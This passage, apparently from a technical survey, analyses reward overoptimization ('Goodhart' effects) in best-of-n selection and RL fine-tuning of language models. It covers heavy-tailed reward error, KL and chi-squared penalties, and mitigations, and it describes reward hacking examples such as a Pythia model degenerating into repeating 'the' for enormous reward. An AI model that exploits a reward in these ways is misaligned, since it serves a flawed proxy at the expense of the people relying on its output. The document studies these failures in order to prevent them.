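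In this limit, side properties unrelated to the error return to their base rates in the base model, as quality does. If good answers are more often formal, selection first increases both quality and formality, then undoes both increases as n grows.

A commenter on Kwa and Thomas's post objected to calling this outcome "catastrophic", arguing that doing no better than at the start is hardly a disaster. Kwa and Thomas replied that they meant the name to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses a skill entirely. They added that the outcome is bad if the base model was unsafe and selection was supposed to make it safe.

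Best-of-n behaves similarly in simulations. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the later paper by Kwa, Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, simulated it with independent quality and error, for n up to 65,536. With normally distributed error, the quality of the selected candidate kept rising as n grew. With moderately heavy-tailed error, it usually peaked at around 100 to 1,000 candidates and then declined. With error from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, selection never improved quality noticeably.

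A dangerous tail may not have a visible effect at ordinary values of n. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top thousandth of the ranking can change the average quality of best-of-10 by at most 1% of the quality range. For best-of-1,000, the limit is 63%. In their simulations with one heavy-tailed error, quality didn't decline up to n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A developer who has tested a few hundred candidates therefore can't assume that quality will keep rising with n.

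### A KL penalty does not fix heavy tails

Developers often rely on a KL penalty to limit the damage from reward errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the penalty can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model. No matter how high the target reward or how small the KL budget, some policy reaches that reward within that budget.

The proof constructs such a policy by making extremely high rewards slightly more common. Under the power law above, one answer in a billion has a reward over 1,000, and the average reward among those answers is 1,500. Raising their frequency to 1% adds about 15 points to the overall average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the frequency of rewards over a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the reward were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same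 gain would require at least 112 nats.

If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base model must have nearly the same average quality as the base model. The higher reward then consists almost entirely of error. Such a policy is hard to detect by sampling, since 99,999 out of 100,000 of its answers look like ordinary output.

The tilted distribution doesn't solve this problem either, because its formula divides by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the base model, and a heavy tail makes that average infinite. The objective then has no optimum, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso say that the low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that ordinary training may well move far from the base model instead. They think failure is more likely when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to keep the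 divergence near a target.

The paper gives an artificial example in which a small language model, Pythia 1B, was trained with a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often it wrote "the". The software adjusted the KL penalty during training. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later its output consisted largely of that word, and its reward exceeded a billion. The paper notes that clipping the rewards would have prevented this. But clipping can distort a goal that is itself heavy-tailed, such as trading profit, by removing the incentive to pursue very large gains and avoid very large losses.

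When error is light-tailed and independent of quality, the KL-regularized optimum improves quality. If quality is also light-tailed and unbounded, the improvement grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks.

Best-of-n avoids the worst version of the problem because it can make any group of answers at most n times as common. Best-of-1,000 could raise the frequency of a group of answers from one in a billion to at most one in a million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that reward under best-of-n can grow no faster than a power of $\log n$ for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones but not power laws. The bound rules out enormous rewards at a small KL divergence, but it doesn't guarantee that a higher reward means higher quality.

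Penalizing chi-squared divergence also helps. It averages the square of each answer's relative change in probability, so it becomes very large when a very rare answer becomes common. The shift with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a coauthor cites a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw that bounds the gap between reward and true quality when chi-squared divergence is limited. The coauthor adds that the method is probably useful only if the reference policy is already capable, since the new policy can't be vastly more likely than the reference policy to reach any particular outcome.

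### Measuring the tails of real reward models

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso first scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two openly available reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, while Starling's were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

Random tokens don't represent a language model's answers well, so the researchers also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. These scores looked approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy upper tail.

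Sampling can easily miss the most extreme rewards, so the researchers then searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed for finding adversarial inputs. The sequences they found did not offer a way to get a high reward with little KL divergence. The best sequence had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and add 13 nats of KL divergence. Keeping only the top answer in about 600,000 would raise the reward much more for the same KL divergence.

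The evidence comes from only two fairly small models. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed. Any reward over a finite set of texts has a maximum, so it cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. The practical test is whether the rewards follow a heavy-tailed curve up to very large values.

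*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy tail" in a different sense. It scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy if many answers score close to the maximum. The paper estimates how heavy the tail is for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and finds wide variation. This suggests that one pooled distribution can hide large differences between prompts, though it doesn't contradict the light tails found for Starling.

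### Error that depends on quality

Vanessa Kosoy, who developed quantilal control, doubts that tail weight is the main issue. In a review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, she calls it implausible that error is independent of quality. A reward usually works well in the situations its designers had in mind and breaks down in others, so its errors don't resemble random noise added to every answer. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, for example, but not in a world full of artificial faces. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well and still misjudge one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

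Kwa and Thomas accept that independence between error and quality is a strong assumption and expect it to fail in practice. Complicated plans, for instance, may have larger effects and also be harder to evaluate. They kept the assumption to show that selection can fail even when error is unrelated to quality. Under independence, selection on the reward can never make average quality worse than the base model's. To get a worse result, they would have had to assume a particular link between error and quality, and they found no simple one.

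They also found that one obvious way to weaken the assumption fails. In their counterexample, quality is a standard normal variable. For answers within one standard deviation of the average, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and for all others it is zero. The reward is unbiased at every level of quality, and its error is always light-tailed, yet strong selection no longer finds excellent answers. Without error, an answer needs a quality of at least 4 to reach a reward of 4, and such answers are extremely rare. Ordinary answers reach that reward through error more than 500 times as often.

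Kwa and Thomas give the limiting quality in this example as 0, the base model's average. It should be 1, because among the ordinary answers the slightly better ones still need less error in their favor to be selected. Their main point still holds. Quality levels off at one standard deviation above average, whereas it would rise without limit if every answer had the larger error, so making the scorer more accurate about very good answers makes selection worse here.

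Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a more damaging version. If the reward's error is normally distributed and varies most at one quality level, best-of-n approaches that level as n grows, even if it is the worst one. As in the third crossover, the answers whose rewards vary more eventually supply most of the extreme rewards, but here this happens even when better answers have a higher average reward. In one of the simulations that failed this way, the reward still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83. A scorer can therefore rank typical answers well while strong selection on its scores still picks answers worse than random ones.

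Dependence doesn't always cause trouble. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let quality and error be jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. If quality varies more than error, average quality above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m,$$

so it keeps rising with the threshold. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, each extra point of reward brings 0.67 points of quality if the two are independent and 0.75 if the covariance is −0.5. Negative dependence helps in this example because a good answer must overcome an unfavourable error to score well.

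In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, by contrast, a lighter tail makes matters worse. Quality is never negative and averages 1, and large errors are more common for poor answers. When the chance of an error above $x$ falls as $x^{-2}$, answers with rewards above 10 have an average quality of about 0.01. When it falls as $x^{-3}$, a lighter tail, the average is about 0.001, because a large error is then stronger evidence of a poor answer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had concluded that the tail of the error determines whether excessive optimization is merely useless or harmful. The heavy-tailed example shows that the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how harmful it is.

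Measurements of real reward models favour Kosoy's side of the argument. If all the error were light-tailed and independent of quality, more selection should not reduce quality, but experiments with reward models have repeatedly found that it does. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso think this happens because error and quality are dependent, though they say other reward models may have heavier tails than the two they tested.

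*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* provides more direct evidence that a reward model's error depends on whether the answer is correct. It reports rewards from six reward models on three pairings of answering model and mathematics benchmark. Correct answers had the higher average reward in all 18 cases, but incorrect answers had the larger reward variance in 16 of them. If error were independent of correctness, the two variances would be equal.

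However, a larger variance doesn't always produce bad winners. Gui, Shao and colleagues looked at the top eighth of the ranking in 65 combinations of task and reward model. Those answers were correct less often than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. The results cover only 32 answers per prompt, so they can't rule out failures further up the ranking.

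## What happens to true quality as n grows

True quality is the most closely studied property that a reward only partly captures. In most experiments, it rises at first as n grows, then falls because selection overoptimizes the reward.

### The 2022 scaling laws

Tracing this curve requires quality scores for many thousands of answers, more than people can label. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored those answers with the gold model.

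If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the gold score under best-of-n, compared with unselected answers, closely fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ measures how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Larger proxies generally reached higher gold scores.

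The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because KL grows only with the logarithm of n, quality can fall very slowly as n grows. If it peaks at n = 50, or 2.9 nats, the gain under this formula returns to zero at 11.7 nats, or about 340,000 candidates.

The gold model is only a stand-in for true quality, though. If it scores confident answers too highly, proxies trained on its labels will probably do the same, and the curve will not show the error.

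### Tasks with checkable answers

Problems with known answers remove that doubt. *From Curiosity to Caution* sampled up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and used several small reward models to choose among them. With every reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers grew. The paper also tested the best reward model, the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST, on two harder benchmarks.

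| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

The collapse on BIG-Bench Hard happened because the reward model scored wrong answers above correct ones. There were enough correct candidates for a different selection rule, also choosing among 512, to be right 22.1% of the time.

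How soon quality starts to fall depends heavily on the reward model. Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 candidates per GSM8K problem from Phi-3-Mini. When OASST selected the answers, accuracy was 5.6% lower than for unselected answers, but with the two largest of their four reward models it was still 12% to 13% higher. Classifiers trained to recognize sound mathematical reasoning often produce the same rise and fall. A scorer can also reduce correctness if it tends to favor the worse of two answers that it rates almost equally.

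### Why there is usually one peak

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rise and then a fall in true quality is inherent to a whole class of selection rules. These rules have a single parameter, such as n, and raising it always shifts probability from lower-ranked answers to higher-ranked ones. Best-of-n is in this class because increasing the number of candidates from $n_1$ to $n_2$ multiplies the probability at rank $u$ by $(n_2/n_1)\,u^{n_2-n_1}$, which increases with $u$.

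For best-of-n the argument is short. Let $v(u)$ be the average true quality of the base model's answers at reward rank $u$. The average quality of the selected answer, and its rate of change as n increases, are

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 v(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du, \qquad V'(n) = \int_0^1 v'(u)\,u^n \log\frac{1}{u}\,du.$$

Suppose quality rises with rank up to some point $u_0$ and falls above it. Ranks below $u_0$ then add to $V'(n)$, and ranks above it subtract. As $n$ grows, $u^n$ shrinks fastest at low ranks, so the positive part shrinks relative to the negative part. Once the total turns negative, it stays negative, so $V(n)$ can peak only once.

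For example, let $v(u) = u - \tfrac{1}{2}u^{50}$. Quality follows rank closely up to about the 94th percentile, where it is 0.92, then falls to 0.5 at the top.

| n | Average reward rank | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 512 | 0.998 | 0.54 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.50 |

The reward misorders only the top 6% of answers, but true quality already peaks at n = 11, when about half of the selected answers come from that 6%.

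Khalaf and colleagues call their theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but the fall in true quality it describes requires quality to rise with score among the lowest-scoring answers and fall with score among the highest-scoring ones. If quality rises with score throughout, more candidates always help. If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, selection first hurts and then helps as n grows. Average quality can also peak below n = 1, in which case even a second candidate lowers it.

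The theorem is also stated too broadly. It covers any bounded true quality, but average quality is guaranteed to have at most one turning point only if true quality has a simple shape, such as a single peak across the ranks. With $v(u) = u - 0.6u^{20} + 0.5u^{1000}$, average quality rises to 0.72 at n = 7, falls to 0.53 near n = 150 and climbs to 0.86 by n = 10,000. A developer who sees quality fall can't be certain that it will keep falling, although a reward model that recovers at the extreme top would be unusual luck.

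### Coverage and reward error

The curve so far depends on how well the reward ranks the base model's answers. It also matters how good those answers are, and how often the good ones appear. Huang and colleagues compare selection with a target distribution $\pi^\star$ of good answers and measure coverage by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the base model's distribution. A larger $C$ means poorer coverage. If answers are simply right or wrong, and the target is the base model's own right answers in their original proportions, then $C = 1/p$, where $p$ is the share of answers that are right. A model that is right 5% of the time has a $C$ of 20, and one that is right 1% of the time has a $C$ of 100.

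Let $\varepsilon$ be the square root of the reward's average squared error on the base model's answers. Huang and colleagues prove that for some combinations of reward and true quality, every method that works by sampling and scoring falls short of the target by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this floor is 0.056 for a $C$ of 20 and 0.125 for a $C$ of 100. No number of samples removes it. Making good answers four times as common in the base model halves the floor, as does halving the reward's error.

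For best-of-n itself, they prove that the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon^2)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term covers the risk that no good answer turns up, and it shrinks as n grows. The second covers the risk that a bad answer gets the highest reward. Best-of-n can make any answer up to n times as likely as it was under the base model, so the reward's average squared error on selected answers can be as high as $n\varepsilon^2$. The best n grows roughly as $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so it is larger when the base model covers good answers poorly (large $C$) or the reward is accurate (small $\varepsilon$).

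Even with the best choice of n, the guarantee for best-of-n is worse than the floor. If the reward's error falls by a factor of 1,000, the floor also falls by a factor of 1,000, but the guarantee for best-of-n improves only by a factor of about 100. A better proof could not close this gap, because for every n there is a problem on which best-of-n does that badly.

The trouble comes from targets that favor a few answers the base model almost never writes. Suppose the target gives a brilliant answer 0.1% of the time, the base model writes it once in ten million draws, and the two otherwise agree. The ratio $\pi^\star/\pi$ is then 10,000 for the brilliant answer, but $C$, its average over the target's answers, is only 11. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the floor when the largest ratio is as small as the average, as in right-or-wrong tasks, where the ratio is $1/p$ for every right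 answer.

### When win rate is the goal

Sriraman and Block dispute the conclusion that best-of-n is second-rate. They point out that developers rarely observe true quality as a number. Developers usually see which of two answers a judge prefers, and they train reward models on the same kind of comparison. Squared error is also an awkward measure for best-of-n, because doubling every reward changes the error but not which answer is selected.

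They therefore change both measures. Success becomes the win rate against an unselected answer, judged by true quality instead of the reward. The reward's error, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, becomes the rate at which it disagrees with true quality about which of two typical answers is better. The shortfall of best-of-n is then at most a constant times

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} \log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}) + E,$$

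where $E$ is the part of the target's probability that exceeds the base model's by more than a factor of $n/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})$. They also prove that no method based on sampling and scoring can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case, provided best-of-n uses the right n. By their account, Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on rare answers with a large effect on average quality, and such answers hardly affect a win rate.

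Both results can be true, and which one matters depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. Because a win rate doesn't measure the size of each win or loss, one disastrous answer in every hundred selected lowers it by at most one percentage point. That failure rate may be acceptable for a chat assistant whose developers care about side-by-side comparisons, but not for a system where one answer could do serious harm.

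Changing the goal doesn't eliminate overoptimization either. The first term of the bound grows in proportion to n. If the reward misjudges 2% of pairs, $n\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ reaches one at n = 50, and the bound gives no guarantee at that n or above.

### Stopping at the peak

The most direct remedy is to keep best-of-n and choose n well. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers scored for both reward and true quality, converts the rewards to ranks, and solves for the n at which average true quality stops improving. It needs the true-quality labels, which might come from a stronger and more expensive model, but not the base model's probabilities.

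A single n for all prompts is a compromise. Huang and colleagues note that a developer may be unable to tell where true quality peaks for a particular prompt. A question the base model nearly always gets right needs few candidates, while a hard one may need hundreds before a right answer appears.

### Limiting the shift instead of the draws

Other remedies allow many draws but limit how far selection can move the distribution. Soft best-of-n chooses among the candidates at random, with weights $e^{r/\lambda}$. Sriraman and Block's variant draws n candidates and returns a random one from the top $1/M$ by reward. This rule is a quantilizer with $q = 1/M$, although they derive it from a penalty on any answer that becomes more than M times as likely as under the base model.

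Huang and colleagues' method, *inference-time pessimism*, penalizes chi-squared divergence. Its ideal distribution multiplies the base probability of each answer by

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{\hat{r}(y) - c}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the caution and the cut-off $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In practice the method estimates $c$ from a batch of draws and then accepts or rejects candidates with probabilities in proportion to this weight. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write four answers with rewards of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. With $\beta = 0.2$, the cut-off is about 0.23, and the answers' chances become 58%, 8%, 33% and 0%. The weight grows in a straight line with the reward, so one very high score can't crowd out everything else as it can with an exponential.

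These rules differ in how much of the prior they preserve. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each rule can multiply an answer's probability by at most the following factor.

| Rule | n = 100 | However large n becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 100 | No limit |
| Soft best-of-n, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 60 | 148 |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 10 | 10 |
| Ideal chi-squared pessimism, $\beta = 0.2$ | 6 | 6 |

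The same factors limit how common a side property can become.

*Smoothing.* The limit for soft best-of-n also controls its KL divergence. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-1/\lambda}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.2$ this never exceeds 5 nats. They convert rewards to ranks before measuring the reward's error, so a reward that distorts the size of differences but keeps the order counts as perfect. In their theory and experiments, smoothing helps most when the reward is poor. With a reliable reward, it mainly loses some of the improvement best-of-n would have achieved.

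Khalaf and colleagues tested smoothing in two ways. The first test used 60,000 answers to one prompt and a reward that matched true quality except among the highest-scoring answers, where the ranking was reversed. When the reversed part was the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature produced about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around n = 50. In the second test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong, and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. When quality rose and then fell under best-of-n, tuning the temperature kept it at its peak. When the reward conflicted with quality from the start, the best setting was no selection, which leaves the base model's distribution unchanged.

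They also propose Best-of-Poisson, a one-parameter rule that runs best-of-n with a random number of candidates. At the same average reward rank, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution's, so it approximates the best trade-off between reward and KL. It can still overoptimize if the average number of candidates is too high.

*The top fraction.* Sriraman and Block prove that their variant's shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times

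$$M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + E_M + \frac{1}{n},$$

where $E_M$ is the part of the target's probability that exceeds M times the base model's. Only the last term depends on n, and it shrinks. Extra draws therefore can't make the guarantee worse, whereas in best-of-n the same number controls both the search and the risk. A developer still has to choose M, and for this reason Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where protection at large n isn't needed. They also construct problems on which chi-squared pessimism, with the best possible $\beta$, has many times the win-rate shortfall of their rule.

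Huang and colleagues prove that inference-time pessimism, with a good choice of $\beta$, matches the floor of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ up to a constant for every sufficiently large n. Their experiments compared it with best-of-n at n = 8,192, using Phi-3-Mini as the base model. On GSM8K, they measured each method's change in accuracy from the base model.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimism |
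|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevents a loss when the reward model is weak and makes little difference when it is strong. On two other benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, the margins of error were four to six points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favors pessimism, because the researchers used the best value of $\beta$ but left n at 8,192. Sriraman and Block observe that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than pessimism in these experiments. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because best-of-n is already close to optimal on right-or-wrong tasks like these.

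### Adjusting to the prompt or the answer

A fixed amount of caution will be too much for some prompts and too little for others. Best-of-Tails, the method that Hsu and colleagues propose, sets it separately for each prompt. The setting depends on how the candidates' scores bunch near the top. If very high scores are rare, it weights candidates almost exponentially, like soft best-of-n. If many candidates score close to the maximum, it moves towards the straight-line weights of pessimism. A number $a$ between 1 and 2 controls the mixture, and each candidate's weight is

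$$\left[1 + (a-1)\frac{r}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(a-1)}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, a candidate that scores 1 is 12 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5 when $a$ is close to 1, 2.4 times as likely at $a = 1.5$, and 1.7 times as likely at $a = 2$. The prior therefore has much more influence at the cautious end, where $a$ is larger.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 candidates on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, using three base models and four reward models. They also tested it on a set of general instructions, where a larger reward model's scores served as the true quality. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n often lost quality at large n, and pessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails typically reached higher quality than pessimism and kept it as n grew. But its estimate of the top scores is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, and the formula that turns the estimate into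 $a$ is a rule of thumb. The method also uses only the rewards, not their errors, so many high scores may mean that the reward model overrates answers or that the question is easy.

*From Curiosity to Caution* instead adjusts each answer's score. The researchers trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base model. The network predicts these features well for familiar answers and badly for strange ones, so its squared error measures how atypical an answer is. The selection rule subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a laundry problem first of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

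On GSM8K, selecting by the adjusted score gave a peak accuracy of 82.6% and an accuracy of 81.1% at n = 512, compared with 79.3% and 71.5% for the reward alone. The paper describes the improvement as steady for every n, but the adjusted score's accuracy fell 1.5 points from its peak to n = 512. The largest gain the paper claims, 15.5%, is the relative difference between the adjusted score's peak accuracy and the reward's accuracy at n = 512.

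A network that predicts the features too well also predicts them well for strange answers, so it no longer singles those answers out. The largest networks had about half the prediction error of the small ones, but their accuracy at n = 512 was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for the small ones. Predicting the features of a random network, a common technique in reinforcement learning, worked much worse. Its best accuracy at n = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for predicting the reward model's features.

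The paper's theory supports the method less directly than its experiments do. The theory models answers as points drawn from a normal distribution, with true quality and reward as linear functions of each point's position. Under these assumptions, the reward's errors slow the growth of quality but never reverse it. If the reward's error varies as much as true quality, ordinary best-of-n achieves 71% of the possible improvement at every n. The theorem therefore shows that caution can speed up the gains, but it does not show that caution prevents the fall in quality seen on GSM8K.

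On the two harder benchmarks, the best rule was to return the most typical candidate without using the reward. At n = 512 this scored 11.9% on MATH-500 and 22.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 10.1% and 11.0% for the reward and penalty together. The researchers had trained the network only on GSM8K answers, so "typical" here meant typical of how the base model solves grade-school problems. On these tasks, typicality was a better guide to correctness than the reward model. The same rule would do harm wherever the base model's usual answer is wrong, because it would pick that answer more reliably than a random draw does.

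## Format, length, diversity and values: what experiments show

A side property's odds after selection are its prior odds multiplied by a factor that reflects how much selection favors or disfavors it. Measuring the property before and after selection therefore shows the size of that factor. Formatting is easy to test because a program can count bold words and list items. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *From Lists to Emojis*.

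### Bold text and lists

The researchers first tested the scorers. They collected answers that contained a pattern such as bold text, made copies without the pattern, and had seven preference models choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs for each pattern. An unbiased model would choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 89.5% of pairs, and five of the six open models chose it in 77.5% to 99%. The models differed much more on emojis, with one choosing the emoji version in 97% of pairs and another in 15%. Selection can therefore make the same habit in a generator more or less common, depending on the scorer.

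A few hundred comparisons can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison containing bold text or lists from a training set, and a reward model trained on the rest chose bold text in 57.5% of matched pairs and lists in 51%. When they added comparisons in which the formatted version always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figures rose to 88% for bold text and 77.5% for lists.

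For the best-of-n test, the researchers trained one reward model on both kinds of added comparison. It scored bold text higher in 83% of matched pairs and lists higher in 80%. They then used it to select among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to about 2,800 prompts. As n grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Selection favored formatting only weakly, multiplying the odds of bold text by 1.44 and the odds of lists by 1.36. If the base rate were the same for every prompt, a reward that ranked every bold answer above every plain one would have raised the share of answers with bold text to 67% with only two candidates. The matched pairs differed only in formatting, but independent candidates also differ in content, accuracy and length, and those differences probably determine most selections.

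Selection may have affected some individual prompts more than these totals suggest. Suppose a model always uses bold text on 40% of prompts, never uses it on 50%, and uses it half the time on the remaining 10%. Selection can change the rate of bold text only in the last group. If it multiplies the odds of bold text by four, the rate in that group rises from 50% to 80%, but the overall rate rises only from 45% to 48%.

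Training changed formatting much more. For these experiments, Zhang and colleagues started from a different model, Llama-3-8B-SFT, which hardly ever wrote bold text. They used the reward model with both biases and compared three methods. Offline direct preference optimization (DPO) samples answers once from the starting model and trains on the best and worst answer to each prompt. Iterative DPO does this in three rounds, with fresh answers from the updated model each time. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, also trains on the current model's answers.

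| Method | Answers with bold text | Odds multiplied by | Answers with lists | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, from Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 42.8% to 51.9% | 1.4 | 57.1% to 64.4% | 1.4 |
| Offline DPO, from Llama-3-8B-SFT | 0.37% to 4.2% | 12 | 27.0% to 44.8% | 2.2 |
| PPO, from Llama-3-8B-SFT | 0.37% to 22.7% | 79 | 27.0% to 46.9% | 2.4 |
| Iterative DPO, from Llama-3-8B-SFT | 0.37% to 26.9% | 99 | 27.0% to 55.6% | 3.4 |

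The starting models differ, so the gap between 1.4 and 99 doesn't cleanly measure what training adds. The gap is much smaller for lists, which both starting models often used. The two forms of DPO are easier to compare because they started from the same model and scored the same number of answers. The odds of bold text ended up about eight times as high with iterative DPO, in which each round draws answers from a model that the previous round has already shifted, as with the other form. Best-of-n would have needed at least 85 candidates to raise bold text from 0.37% to 26.9%, even with a reward that ranked every bold answer first.

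The model's skills changed far less than its formatting. After iterative DPO, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 76.9% to 80.5%, and its score on a programming benchmark fell from 63.4% to 62.8%.

### Length, and what can replace it

Preference data also favors long answers. In the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, the answers people chose when comparing chatbots averaged 192 words, and the ones they rejected averaged 160. On another benchmark, the answers GPT-4 chose averaged 325 words, and the ones it rejected averaged 239. Training can take this preference to an extreme. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that answers under PPO approached the maximum length the model could generate.

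An obvious remedy is to penalize length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning and subtracted a fixed amount of reward for every hundred tokens. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused both changes.

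A simple calculation shows how the same thing could happen under best-of-n. Measure length $L$ and confidence $C$ in standard deviations, and suppose they have a correlation of −0.5, because careful answers with many qualifications run long. Let the reward be $Q + L + 0.5C$, where $Q$ is some quality unrelated to either. If all three are normally distributed, best-of-10 has these effects:

| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
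|---|---|---|
| $Q + L + 0.5C$ | +0.87 | 0 |
| $Q + 0.5C$, after removing the bonus for length | −0.34 | +0.69 |

The original reward contained bonuses for both confidence and length. Longer answers were less confident, so the length bonus cancelled the effect of the confidence bonus. A developer who removed the length bonus would see shorter answers and might not think to check whether confidence had changed.

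Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that has moved the bias elsewhere, even when the true quality of every answer is known. An evaluator also has to examine the answers that the repaired reward leads to. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. They recommend testing each repair on at least two generators, under best-of-n or training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

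Zhang and colleagues reduced their reward model's formatting bias by adding a second output that absorbs the reward for bold text and lists. The preference for bold text in matched pairs fell from 89% to 50.5%, with little loss of accuracy on a standard benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues' argument applies here too, since it implies that we can't tell from these figures whether selection would then favor some other feature.

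### Diversity

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, measured vocabulary under best-of-2 using the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a collection of texts divided by the total number of words. The ratio rose in two comparisons, from 0.1000 to 0.1034 and from 0.1025 to 0.1056. Selection therefore did not narrow the vocabulary, but the increase of about 3% is weak evidence of more varied writing. Longer texts repeat more words, so a small change in length could have the same effect.

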